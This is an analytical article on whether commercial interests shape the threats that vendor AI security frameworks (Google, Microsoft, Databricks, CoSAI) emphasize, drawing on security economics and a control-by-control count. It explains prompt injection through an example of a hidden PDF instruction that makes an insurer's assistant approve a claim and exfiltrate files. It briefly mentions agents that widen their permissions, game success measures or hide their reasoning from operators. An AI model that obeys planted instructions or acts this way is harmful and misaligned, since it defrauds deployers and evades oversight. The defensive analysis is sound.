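# How commercial interests shape the threats vendor AI security frameworks emphasize

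## Who writes AI security frameworks, and what do they sell?

An AI security framework is a document that lists the risks of building and running AI systems, such as attacks on the model or leaks of the data behind it, and recommends measures against them. Companies that sell AI models, cloud computing and security software write much of this guidance. Google, Microsoft and the data-platform company Databricks each publish their own, and a coalition in which sellers hold most of the seats publishes a growing number of papers. The guidance is free and often detailed, and a security team that has never had to protect an AI system may have little else to start from. But these companies also have products to sell to that team, and some of the risks are in those products.

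Here, a vendor is any company that sells AI models, AI platforms or security products. A vendor framework is a document in which a vendor, or a coalition led by vendors, lists AI security risks and recommends how to address them. If enough organisations adopt a framework, it starts to define adequate security, either through a formal standard or through common practice. This process, called norm-setting, is why vendors' interests matter beyond their own customers.

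### The parts of an AI application

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that reads claims and drafts replies. The assistant uses a model, which is software trained to turn a text into a response. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and offers it to others. The platform provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Databricks, hosts the model and supplies the computing, storage and access controls around it. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that builds a model into a product or process and puts it to use. It writes the application, meaning the standing instructions to the model and the connections to other software, and supplies the data, here its claim files. Its staff and customers are the users.

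Who secures which part depends on what the deployer buys. According to a Microsoft e-book for customers, an organisation that rents only infrastructure and brings its own model must secure the model, the data and the application. If it builds on Microsoft's hosted AI services, it secures its own application and the way people use it. If it buys a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, it still manages how people use the service and protects the data that goes in and comes out. A table that divides security duties between provider and customer in this way is called a shared-responsibility model. One company can also fill several roles, as Google does by training models, hosting them and selling applications built on them.

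Many newer applications are agents. In an agent, the model breaks a task into steps, picks tools such as a database query or an email program, uses them, looks at the result, and continues until it has finished.

### Attacks, controls and what remains

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often in a document or web page it reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A claimant might hide a line in an attached PDF telling the insurer's AI assistant to approve the claim. A plain question-answering system will usually just give a corrupted answer, but an agent can act on the planted instruction. CoSAI, the vendor coalition, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that starts making fraudulent payments under a shared account, with no clear record of who authorised them. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to break its own rules, such as by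 writing malware. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a risk, such as a filter on incoming prompts or a rule that a person must approve every payment. A control catalog lists controls, usually matched to the risks they treat. Residual risk is what remains after all the agreed controls are in place. Prompt injection always leaves some residual risk because filters miss some attacks. In its catalog, *Controls*, Google tells both model creators and model users to inventory, measure and monitor residual risk.

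A provider-origin risk is one caused by the provider's model, data practices, systems or decisions. Examples include poisoned training data, a break-in at the provider, and the provider's decision to withdraw a model that customers depend on. Some risks, such as prompt injection, are hard to classify because they exploit a weakness in the provider's model, but the deployer decides what the model may read and do.

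### The documents and their authors

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework, SAIF, in 2023. *Why SAIF?* describes it as an external version of the framework Google uses internally, intended for any organisation that creates AI models, products or features. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the current version, SAIF 2.0, which adds guidance on agents. Google also gave SAIF's risk data to CoSAI, so agreement between CoSAI's risk map and Google's isn't independent confirmation. Google sells models, a cloud platform and security services, and Google Cloud offers advice on implementing SAIF's "technology-agnostic" controls on its own platform.

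Microsoft spreads its guidance over several documents. The closest to a general framework is the AI section of its cloud security benchmark. The benchmark's second version, a preview, contains seven AI recommendations, and Microsoft describes it as focused on Azure, its cloud platform. Customers can check many of the benchmark's settings automatically through more than 420 built-in Azure policies. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) added tools and guidance for agents in June. ("Zero trust" means that no user, device or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network.) Amazon also advises customers of AWS, its cloud business, in several separate documents.

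Databricks sells a platform on which companies store data and build AI systems. Its AI security framework reached version 3.0 in March 2026, with 97 risks and 73 controls, and Databricks (2026) addresses it to security teams, data practitioners and business leaders. In an earlier edition, *Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF)*, Khawaja, Pamulapati and Albano (2024) give their jobs as field chief information security officer, field security engineer and product marketing manager. This mix is ordinary for a white paper and doesn't make the contents wrong, but it suggests that the company expected the paper to help with sales as well as security. Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues, in *Agentic AI Security*, credit outside reviewers and contributors to the latest edition, including some at the software company Atlassian and the credit bureau Experian.

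Cisco approaches AI security as a security vendor, though it also sells networking equipment. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduced version 2 of the company's framework, which adds a category for failures of autonomy, where an agent widens its own permissions, replaces its goal or games the measure of its success. Security vendors and platform vendors are often partners. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has connected its AI security product to Databricks' platform, and its *Securing the Agentic AI Frontier* presents the combination as a new standard for AI security.

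The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), housed by the non-profit standards consortium OASIS Open, launched in July 2024. Its founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Cisco were also founding members. By February 2026 the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides duties between providers and customers.

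CoSAI's *Leadership Team* lists 44 organisations on the governing board, nine of them premier sponsors. Five of the 44 are universities or research institutes, and one, CyberPeace, is a citizens' movement for online safety. PayPal, the health insurer Humana and the information company Thomson Reuters are there mainly as companies that use AI or build it into other products. Nearly all the rest sell models, chips, cloud services, security software or advice.

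Premier sponsors pay $70,000 a year, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. Other companies pay between $2,600 and $31,500 depending on size, and universities pay $1,300. A member gets a board seat and one vote. Members approve CoSAI's specifications, choose which papers go forward as OASIS standards and decide when to submit work to international bodies such as ISO. They also get publicity, including the chance to "attract prospects" by promoting their use cases on the coalition's website. Anyone may join the technical work for free. The one-vote rule limits the influence of the largest sponsors, but it doesn't stop members from voting for an interest that most of them share.

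The Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from CoSAI, had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Judging whether vendors' threat lists are skewed requires comparing them with lists from organisations that have nothing to sell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a volunteer-based foundation for software security, falls between these organisations and the vendors. It has no product, but it offers companies visibility in return for sponsoring its AI Exchange, a guide of more than 200 pages.

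| Document | Author | Current version | Intended reader | What the author sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Google | 2.0, October 2025 | Organisations that create AI models, products or features | Models, cloud platform, security services |
| Cloud security benchmark, AI section | Microsoft | Version 2, preview | Azure customers | Cloud platform, AI assistants, security software |
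| Guidance for AWS customers | Amazon | Several documents, no common version | AWS customers and partners | Cloud platform, models, security services |
| Databricks AI Security Framework | Databricks | 3.0, March 2026 | Security teams, data practitioners, business leaders | Data and AI platform |
| AI security and safety framework | Cisco | Version 2, undated | Security, governance, research and policy staff | Networking equipment, security products |
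| Papers and risk map | CoSAI | Separate papers, the latest from October 2026 | Practitioners and developers | Memberships; most members are vendors |
| AI Exchange | OWASP | Continually revised | Security practitioners and standard makers | Sponsorships |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | First version 2023 | Organisations that build or use AI | Nothing (government agency) |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Continually revised | Security analysts and testers | Research for government |

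The vendors and non-vendors that write these frameworks have ties to each other. CoSAI (2026) reported in July that OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, now sit on its technical steering committee. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) announced in May the launch of a coordinating group whose charter members include NIST, CoSAI and two OWASP projects. Vendors also borrow openly from non-vendor frameworks. Databricks, for example, maps its whole catalog to ATLAS, OWASP and NIST. A mismatch between a vendor's list and a non-vendor list is therefore more informative than a match, which may reflect either the facts or mere borrowing.

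### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

The suspicion that commercial interests shape these frameworks contains three claims: that vendors emphasize threats their products address, that they play down risks that originate with providers, and that they assign the remaining risks to customers. Any one could be true without the others. None requires bad faith, since people who build prompt filters will tend to think of prompt filters first.

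Controls that lead to something the vendor sells are easy to find. Microsoft, for example, has published a list of controls that names the party responsible for each and the product licence that supplies it. But vendors presumably build products for the threats they take seriously, so threats and products would match even if commercial interests had not influenced the list. Of the nine papers CoSAI published between September 2025 and October 2026, four deal with agents, and several members, including Zenity, Harden and Pretxt, sell tools to secure or supervise agents. This is equally consistent with commercial influence and with agents being the most pressing new risk. Better evidence of commercial influence would be a threat that ranks high in vendors' lists but low in ATLAS or NIST, or one that independent lists include but a vendor without a remedy for it leaves out. Evidence against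 it would include controls that any competitor's product can meet, as Databricks says of its own, and prominent warnings about threats that no product on the market treats.

For risks that originate with the provider, the evidence has to come largely from gaps in vendors' documents, and a gap is meaningful only if the subject falls within the document's scope. A document may omit a risk entirely or, less obviously, name it but give the provider nothing to do about it. For poisoned training data, Google makes cleaning the data a job for model creators alone, while Microsoft's benchmark names the same danger and tells the customer to verify and approve models before deploying them. Microsoft can fairly answer that it wrote the benchmark for customers and that its own duties appear elsewhere. The claim would fail if vendors, somewhere in their guidance, named their own likely failures and attached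 to each a duty that an outsider could check.

Counting duties gives only a first impression of how Google's catalog divides residual risk. Of its 24 controls, three apply to model creators alone, six to "model consumers" (roughly the deployers) alone, and 15 to both, though four of those 15 apply to consumers only if they store models themselves. Five of the six consumer-only controls cover the application or the permissions and oversight of agents, which the deployer runs, and the sixth is user education. A duty assigned to a party that cannot carry it out would support the claim that the catalog shifts risk to customers, for instance if a deployer had to answer for a flaw in a model it can neither inspect nor retrain.

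Microsoft calls mitigating AI risks a responsibility it shares with customers. That tells customers who should act, but contracts and the law determine who pays if everyone acts properly and the system still fails. If a provider agreed in writing to cover the cost of faults in its own model, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A liability cap set at a small fraction of the likely damage would be evidence for it.

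## Why might a seller's interests change which threats it names?

People take more care over losses they will bear themselves. The standard example in computer security is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson concluded that problems can be expected wherever the party that could protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

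Countries differ in more than their rules of proof, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those rules. Still, the banks that spent more did worse, which is hard to explain without the difference in who bore the losses. Contracts can also shift losses, as the payment card networks' rules do between banks and shops.

Anderson's lesson is about how much protection companies provide. It may also apply to the threats they write about, depending on who could prevent a loss most cheaply and what buyers can see.

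### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave accident law the economic goal of reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as Hackney (2014) recounts in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*. On this view, a loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The test doesn't depend on who behaved badly, although Calabresi treated justice as a limit on the economic goal.

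Suppose a model has a flaw that lets attackers extract customers' data, and the resulting loss falls on the customers rather than the provider. The provider could fix the flaw for $10 million. If it doesn't, each of 10,000 customers will lose $3,000, or $30 million in all. Each customer can avoid the loss by buying a filter for $2,000.

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider because it can fix the problem for $10 million, while 10,000 filters cost $20 million. But if the provider bears none of the loss, it has no financial reason to pay for the fix. Each customer then sensibly buys a $2,000 filter to avoid a $3,000 loss, and together they spend twice what the fix would have cost. Because no attack succeeds, a count of security incidents doesn't include this waste.

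If the provider sells the filters itself and each one costs $1,500 to supply, it makes $500 per customer, or $5 million in total. Fixing the flaw would cost $10 million and end that income, so the provider is $15 million better off leaving the flaw alone.

A provider that sells filters against an attack has a reason to warn about it often, and even accurately, as something customers must guard against. It has little reason to add that it could remove the underlying flaw itself. A provider with no filter to sell may prefer to avoid the subject, since a warning could put customers off. An independent security company that sells filters also gains from the warning, but it has less reason to hide where the flaw comes from. Commercial interest can therefore lead a company to play down a threat, or to emphasize it while leaving out the cheapest remedy.

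### What would make the provider fix the flaw?

If the law or a contract makes the provider repay customers in full, it faces a $30 million bill and will spend $10 million to avoid it. A cap on liability can remove that incentive. If the cap is $900 per customer, each customer would still lose $2,100 without protection, so it buys the $2,000 filter and has no loss to claim. The provider has a reason to fix the problem only if the cap exceeds $1,000.

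Reputation can also push a provider to fix a flaw. If each customer brings in $5,000 of profit, a provider with no filters to sell will fix the flaw once it expects more than 2,000 customers to leave over it. They will leave only if they learn of the flaw and blame the provider for it. Competition helps only if a rival offers a model without the flaw, which would save each customer $2,000.

Bargaining might remove a provider's incentive to leave a flaw in place and sell filters for it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs little and everyone's rights are clear, the parties will reach the efficient result. The 10,000 customers could pay $1,000 each for the fix and save $1,000 each, but each would do better to let the others pay. More simply, the provider could fix the flaw and raise its price by $1,800 per customer, collecting $18 million and keeping $8 million after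 the cost of the fix. That is more than the $5 million from filters, and each customer still saves $200. Even a provider that sells filters would therefore rather fix the flaw, if customers would pay for the fix. This is a serious objection to the idea that vendors profit from leaving their products weak, and the answer depends on whether customers can tell that the fix is real.

Buyers often can't judge how good a security product is. Ross Anderson illustrates the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars sell. Anderson and Tyler Moore later applied the point to software, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts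 from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They argue that developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code because most users can't tell good security from bad. A filter is easier to sell than a sounder model because the customer can see it block something.

Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but it has its own incentive problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson argues that vendors therefore shop around for the most lenient evaluator, a private-sector version of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them, though disputed cases are not a representative sample.

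Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider and several competing firms that build on its model. The firms bear the cost of safety accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. The provider doesn't, but it can charge more for access to a safer model. It has to bargain with each firm over that gain and keeps only part of it.

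Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. Let φ be the share of the gain that the provider keeps, and let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how well its safety training carries over to the firms' own tasks. If the provider charges by subscription and the firms would do some safety training themselves either way, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that amount. The firms would gain collectively by paying the provider to invest more, but each negotiates with it separately.

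In the model, competition leads customer firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Higher fines or a minimum safety requirement also raise investment, though a strict enough minimum could drive the provider out of the market. An extension in which the provider is liable for accidents gives similar results, presumably because the access fee adjusts depending on who bears the loss. Liability may then matter most where customers accept standard terms and cannot bargain. The model covers lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks, and it assumes that the firms are alike.

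In both Tsoy's model and the worked example, the losses fall on someone in the market. But if the insurer's assistant leaks a claimant's medical history, much of the harm falls on the claimant, who bought nothing from the model provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties, arrive late or are hard to trace.

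### When the customer should pay

In the worked example, filters would be the cheaper solution if the fix cost $50 million or if only 3,000 customers were exposed. Advising customers to protect themselves therefore doesn't prove that a vendor is biased. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument about securities law. It argues that a brokerage using a general-purpose model can probably prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer can, because the brokerage has a compliance team and knows the rules of its trade. The legal scholar Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks the developer or the adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider when an AI system gives bad financial or legal advice. Which party can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the task and on what each party controls.

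AI also makes the test harder to apply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a test for liability without proof of fault, which legal scholars associate with the "best decision maker", the party best placed to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. In a simple accident, this is often also the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that AI separates the two roles. A doctor or loan officer who acts on a model's output seems best placed to catch its mistakes, but does not control the training data or the monitoring that would reveal a pattern of them. Segal would place liability on whoever can observe and manage the risk across all users, which will often be the provider.

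Making a single party bear the loss also has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates a standard result from the economics of accidents, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't bear some of the loss will tend to do too little. In the worked example, customers guaranteed full repayment would have no reason to buy even a $5 filter.

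### Do security companies report the threats that pay?

Economic reasoning can identify a motive but can't show whether companies act on it. The nearest direct evidence concerns threat reports, which are public accounts of hacking campaigns, their victims and their methods. Companies that sell private intelligence and network defence publish most of these reports. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) suspected that these companies would neglect attacks on activists, journalists and non-profit groups, who can rarely afford their services. They also reasoned, much as in the used-car argument, that because buyers can't measure the quality of a defence, a security company advertises its skill by dissecting a dramatic attack on an important target.

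One study coded 700 threat reports from 2009 to 2018 by victim, location and suspected attacker. Companies published 629 of them, and independent research centres published 71. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13%, mentioned a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Meanwhile, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that spyware infrastructure spread from 12 countries in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

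Company and independent reports also described different attacks on civil society. Company reports covered three operations in Egypt and none elsewhere in Africa or in South America. The independent reports, though far fewer, covered 12 in Africa and six in South and Central America. Companies named a suspected government in 40 cases, and in 35 of them it was China, Russia or Iran. Independent researchers attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to governments that companies never named in their reports, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

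The independent centres look for attacks on civil society, so their reports can't show the true proportions. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and use those reports only to show that companies were missing real attacks. Following one attacker gives a better check. Of 57 company reports on APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, 36% belonged to civil society, second only to the military.

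The companies might not have known that civil society was being targeted. Maschmeyer and colleagues looked for signs of this in five company reports on Tropic Trooper, a group that had attacked Tibetan activists. None of the five mentioned civil society. But the report by the consultancy PwC cited Citizen Lab's research on the group, so PwC at least had the information available. The report by the security company Trend Micro listed a domain name that referred to Tibetan news among its technical evidence, though an analyst could have copied the name without thinking about who would visit it.

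The study gives stronger evidence of a pattern in what vendors report than of the motive behind it. Attacks on activists often use cheap, familiar methods, and researchers who prefer to write about new techniques would neglect them even if they had nothing to sell. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three of the study's cases. The missing threats were attacks on people who don't buy security products, so the study supports the claim that vendors emphasize what they can sell, but it isn't evidence about whether they hide faults in their own products.

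A skew of this kind can spread to news coverage. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, a later study, describes a "double bias" in which journalists select from what the companies have already selected. But it found no significant link between the amount of coverage and whether the attack came from one of the West's main adversaries.

### What do AI companies study?

For AI itself, the closest comparison is between company and university research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search followed by a check with an AI model identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model then sorted these into eight categories using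 their titles and abstracts.

The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. They paid much less attention to what happens once a product is in use. Strauss and colleagues also ran a separate keyword search for high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. These topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'.

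A difference of two percentage points is small. If universities, which have no model to sell, also devote only 6% of their papers to these subjects, commercial interest can't explain most of the neglect. The detailed counts are mixed. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had 9 papers on medicine to the universities' 53, a wider gap than in their total output (1,527 to 3,578). On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the companies had 24 papers and the universities 28, so the companies wrote about it twice as often relative to their output.

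The companies in the study did research alignment, which covers models that deceive people or seek power, and testing, which looks for flaws before release. Both concern defects in the provider's own product. The study therefore counts against the broad complaint that companies avoid looking at faults in their models, though it supports the complaint that they neglect harms in deployment. However, a company could publish research on a flaw and still leave it out of its security guidance to customers.

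There are other reasons for caution. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to both commercial incentives and a concern with catastrophic risks from AI, and the counts don't show how much each contributes. A search of titles and abstracts will also miss some papers, and the data exclude work that companies don't publish. That unpublished share may be growing, since Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

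Selective publication is a concern in AI security too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines using AI to find software vulnerabilities, warns that most published campaigns come from well-resourced organisations with strong reasons to report success. Failed campaigns and large numbers of false alarms are much less likely to become public. The warning does not quantify how much evidence is missing.

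### Innocent explanations and how to test them

A company may write about the threats it knows, because its staff see attacks on their own customers through their own tools. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) reports that Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid intelligence of two leading vendors, found only 2.5 to 4% overlap in the hacking groups the vendors tracked. Two honest companies could therefore publish very different threat lists, and each list would match the company's products because the company had built them for the threats it saw.

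Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaving a risk out of a framework when the company's own publications describe that risk. Strauss and colleagues' results show that the large AI companies study the flaws of models intensively. If one of them left such a flaw out of its customer guidance, it could hardly claim that it didn't know, though a small security company that has never trained a model could.

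A framework may also leave out the provider's duties because of its intended readers. Microsoft, for example, wrote its benchmark for customers. The omission is reasonable for a flaw in the training process, which customers can't fix. It is harder to defend when advice could help customers reduce a risk, for instance by keeping a second supplier ready or asking for prompt notice of a break-in. If independent guidance for the same readers includes such advice and the vendor's doesn't, the choice of reader can't explain the difference.

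Even authors with nothing to sell have their own priorities, so some difference between threat lists is normal. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) scored 112 documents from 25 countries on 25 ethical concepts. Documents from non-governmental organisations covered a wider range of these concepts, while government documents gave priority to economic growth and unemployment.

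A vendor may also deal with a risk privately. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle vulnerability reports, cautions that public policies don't reveal a company's internal tests and safeguards. Contracts, audit reports and the technical documents released with a model can show whether the vendor has taken responsibility for the risk elsewhere.

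Fear of lawsuits can also keep companies silent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI, reports that companies sometimes suppress an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Making providers liable could therefore lead them to fix more flaws but write about fewer of them, unless the law also required disclosure.

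The timing of a vendor's warnings offers the best chance of telling whether they reflect commercial interest or expertise. Suppose a vendor begins to stress a threat shortly before it launches a product against it, although the number of attacks hasn't changed and its researchers described the threat years earlier. What the vendor knew can't explain why it waited. If the warnings came well before the product, or continued after the vendor abandoned it, the desire to sell the product would be a poor explanation for them.

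## Do vendors' control catalogs lead to their own products?

Databricks' catalog mostly leads to its own products. Of the 73 controls in the current edition, 55 name Databricks or one of its products, and each of the 97 risks leads to at least one of those 55. Google's catalog has 24 controls and names no products. But Google sells products that perform some of those controls and explains elsewhere how to use them, so counting product names partly measures how a company arranges its documents. It is more useful to ask whether the products changed the advice. Databricks' products clearly shaped the controls in its framework, but there is much less evidence that they shaped the list of risks.

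### How the Databricks catalog grew

*Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) Version 1.1* (Khawaja, Pamulapati and Albano, 2024) listed 55 risks. The February 2025 edition raised the total to 62, and the 2026 extension on agents raised it to 97. These totals include some risks more than once. In the 2025 edition, three risk titles, including "model inversion" (reconstructing private training data by querying a model), each appear twice under different parts of the system.

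The number of controls is less clear. Databricks now says the 2025 edition had 67 controls, but the highest control number in that edition's risk tables is 64. The other three must therefore have matched none of the listed risks or been added later. The company also gives the number of new controls in 2026 as both six and seven, but they are numbered 68 to 73, so six is correct.

Databricks' wording became more neutral between editions. In 2024, Khawaja and colleagues wrote that the "concepts" applied to teams that don't use Databricks. In 2025, the company said the same of the "controls", called them "platform-agnostic", and moved its chapter on the Databricks platform to an appendix. Both editions state that the company did the work mostly for its own customers.

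### From a risk to a product feature

The catalog divides an AI system into 13 components, such as raw data, model serving and, since 2026, agents. Each component has a numbered list of risks, and each risk has a list of controls. A second table explains how to implement each control on the Databricks platform, with links to the product documentation.

The second table also labels each control by the effort it takes. Seventeen controls are "out-of-the-box", meaning Databricks customers have them by default. Another 13 are settings to configure, 42 take some work to implement, and one is staff training. A reader on another platform would have to check whether that platform has equivalents of the 17 default controls.

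Prompt injection shows how the chain works. The 2025 edition lists it as risk 9.1, under model serving, with 14 controls. The 2026 extension lists it again as risk 13.16, under servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Databricks calls prompt injection the most critical MCP risk and gives it 18 controls.

In the earlier example of the insurer's claims assistant, a claimant sends a PDF with a hidden instruction to approve the claim and email other claimants' files to an outside address. Several of the 18 controls keep strangers off the system, including single sign-on, a list of permitted network addresses and private network connections. They don't stop this PDF, because a claims handler uploads it in the normal way.

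Other controls limit what the assistant can do once the PDF has misled it. Under control 64, the assistant acts with the identity of the person using it, and Unity Catalog, Databricks' permission system, checks each request against that person's rights. The assistant can't open files the claims handler can't open, but it can still approve the claim if the handler could. Control 56 restricts outgoing connections, which may stop the assistant from sending files to the attacker. Three more controls record requests, access and the assistant's intermediate steps, which would help the insurer find out what happened.

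Control 54, "Implement AI guardrails", is the closest to a filter for the hidden instruction. Databricks describes four functions for it: blocking harmful content such as hate speech, detecting personal data, keeping conversations to approved topics, and blocking keywords. It suggests using the keyword filter, for example, to stop the model from talking about competitors. None of the four functions looks specifically for planted instructions. Under control 73, on managing prompts, Databricks acknowledges that a good detector for prompt injection would be a stronger measure, but the 18 controls don't include one. The 2025 entry for prompt injection directed readers to a list of third-party tools, but the 2026 entry doesn't.

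### How many controls name a product?

The count below covers the descriptions of all 73 controls in the 2026 edition. A control counts as linked to a product if its description names Databricks, one of its brands or one of its features. The documentation links under each description don't count. MLflow and Delta Lake have their own row because Databricks started both projects but anyone can use them as open-source software. Some cases need judgement. For example, "AI Guardrails" counts as a product although the name is almost generic.

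| What the description names | All 73 controls | The 18 controls for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks or one of its products | 55 | 15 |
| Only MLflow or Delta Lake | 10 | 2 |
| No product, but web addresses at Databricks | 1 | 0 |
| No product | 7 | 1 |

Counting the controls' titles and counting their links would lead to opposite conclusions. None of the 73 titles mentions Databricks or one of its brands, and most are ordinary security advice, such as "Encrypt data at rest" and "Monitor audit logs", which a company could follow on any serious platform. But even the seven controls that name no product have links to Databricks' website.

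The control titles support Databricks' claim that its method works on any platform, except for five that cover Databricks' own security testing, incident response, staff access, software development and compliance certificates. A customer can't implement these, only choose a provider that does them well. Databricks does give some figures that a customer could compare with a rival's. Its policy is to fix critical vulnerabilities within 14 days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium-severity ones within 60.

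According to the mapping, the company's products can treat every risk. All 62 risks in the 2025 edition and all 35 in the 2026 extension have at least one control that names a Databricks product.

That perfect score means little, because the catalog doesn't rate how well a control works against a risk. The longest list in the agent extension, with 21 controls, is for "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", which includes agents that hide their reasoning from the people who run them. Nobody has a reliable remedy for this. The first control on the list is single sign-on, which keeps intruders out but doesn't stop a model from deceiving people. Audit logs, which record attacks but don't prevent them, are a control for 33 of the 35 agent risks. The length of a list mostly reflects how many parts of the platform an agent touches.

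The 2025 edition was more open about the limits of Databricks' products. It sent readers to a collection of third-party tools for 10 of its 62 risks, and it also named specific techniques from outside the company for models whose decisions are hard to explain. None of the 35 agent risks has a similar note.

### Where products change the advice

Sometimes a vendor recommends a sound control but attaches a product that does something else. For high-stakes actions, Databricks recommends that a person verify the action before the agent uses a tool, and refers readers to control 66, "Use Human-in-the-loop feedback". That control's description is about MLflow's tools for collecting comments from an application's users. Such comments may improve the next version of the insurer's assistant, but they won't stop a fraudulent payment. A team that implemented the control as described could mistake a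 feedback form for human approval.

Control 48 has a similar problem. Its title recommends a "hardened" runtime, meaning a software environment with fewer openings for attackers. But in the description, Databricks praises ready-made libraries, cost management, a better user interface and training resources, and never explains what makes the environment harder to attack. Control 26, on further training a model with a company's own data, is listed as a control against false or misleading answers. Further training may help with those, but Databricks lapses into sales copy when it tells readers to "customize large AI models to beat your competition".

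The six controls that were new in 2026 are closely tied to the platform:

- Control 68 is to use MCP servers that Databricks manages.
- Control 69 is to host other MCP servers as Databricks apps.
- Control 70 is to connect to outside servers through Databricks' managed connections.
- Control 71 is to register agents in Unity Catalog.
- Control 72 is to store an agent's working memory securely, with links to a Databricks database product.
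- Control 73 is to manage prompts in MLflow.

When Veuve and colleagues announced the six new controls, they described them as including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), isolation and human oversight. But every control they cite for those principles is numbered 67 or lower, so none is among the six. They therefore presented general security principles as the additions, when the new controls were mostly instructions for using Databricks features.

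The new controls can still be useful. A company that runs agents on Databricks needs to know how to connect them safely, and an instruction to "secure your MCP servers" would leave most of the work to the reader. The best defence of product mappings is that a security team can act on a control that names the setting, links to its documentation and estimates the effort. The descriptions of controls 48 and 66 fail by that standard because they don't help the reader do what the control is for.

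Some of the most useful advice needs no particular product. Veuve and colleagues adopt software developer Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it can read private data, take in untrusted content, and change things or communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. The insurer could let its assistant read claims and draft decisions but leave every payment and email to a person. That takes staff time, but it works on any platform.

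### Were the risks chosen to fit the products?

A match between risks and products may only mean that the company built products for the risks it found. Databricks says its security team considered the risks and then built controls into the platform. It drew the 62 risks from the types of model its customers use, customers' questions, security reviews of their systems, workshops and surveys. These sources would produce a list that suits Databricks customers, and therefore Databricks products, even if nobody picked risks to help sales. The list would also miss problems that those customers rarely have or don't notice.

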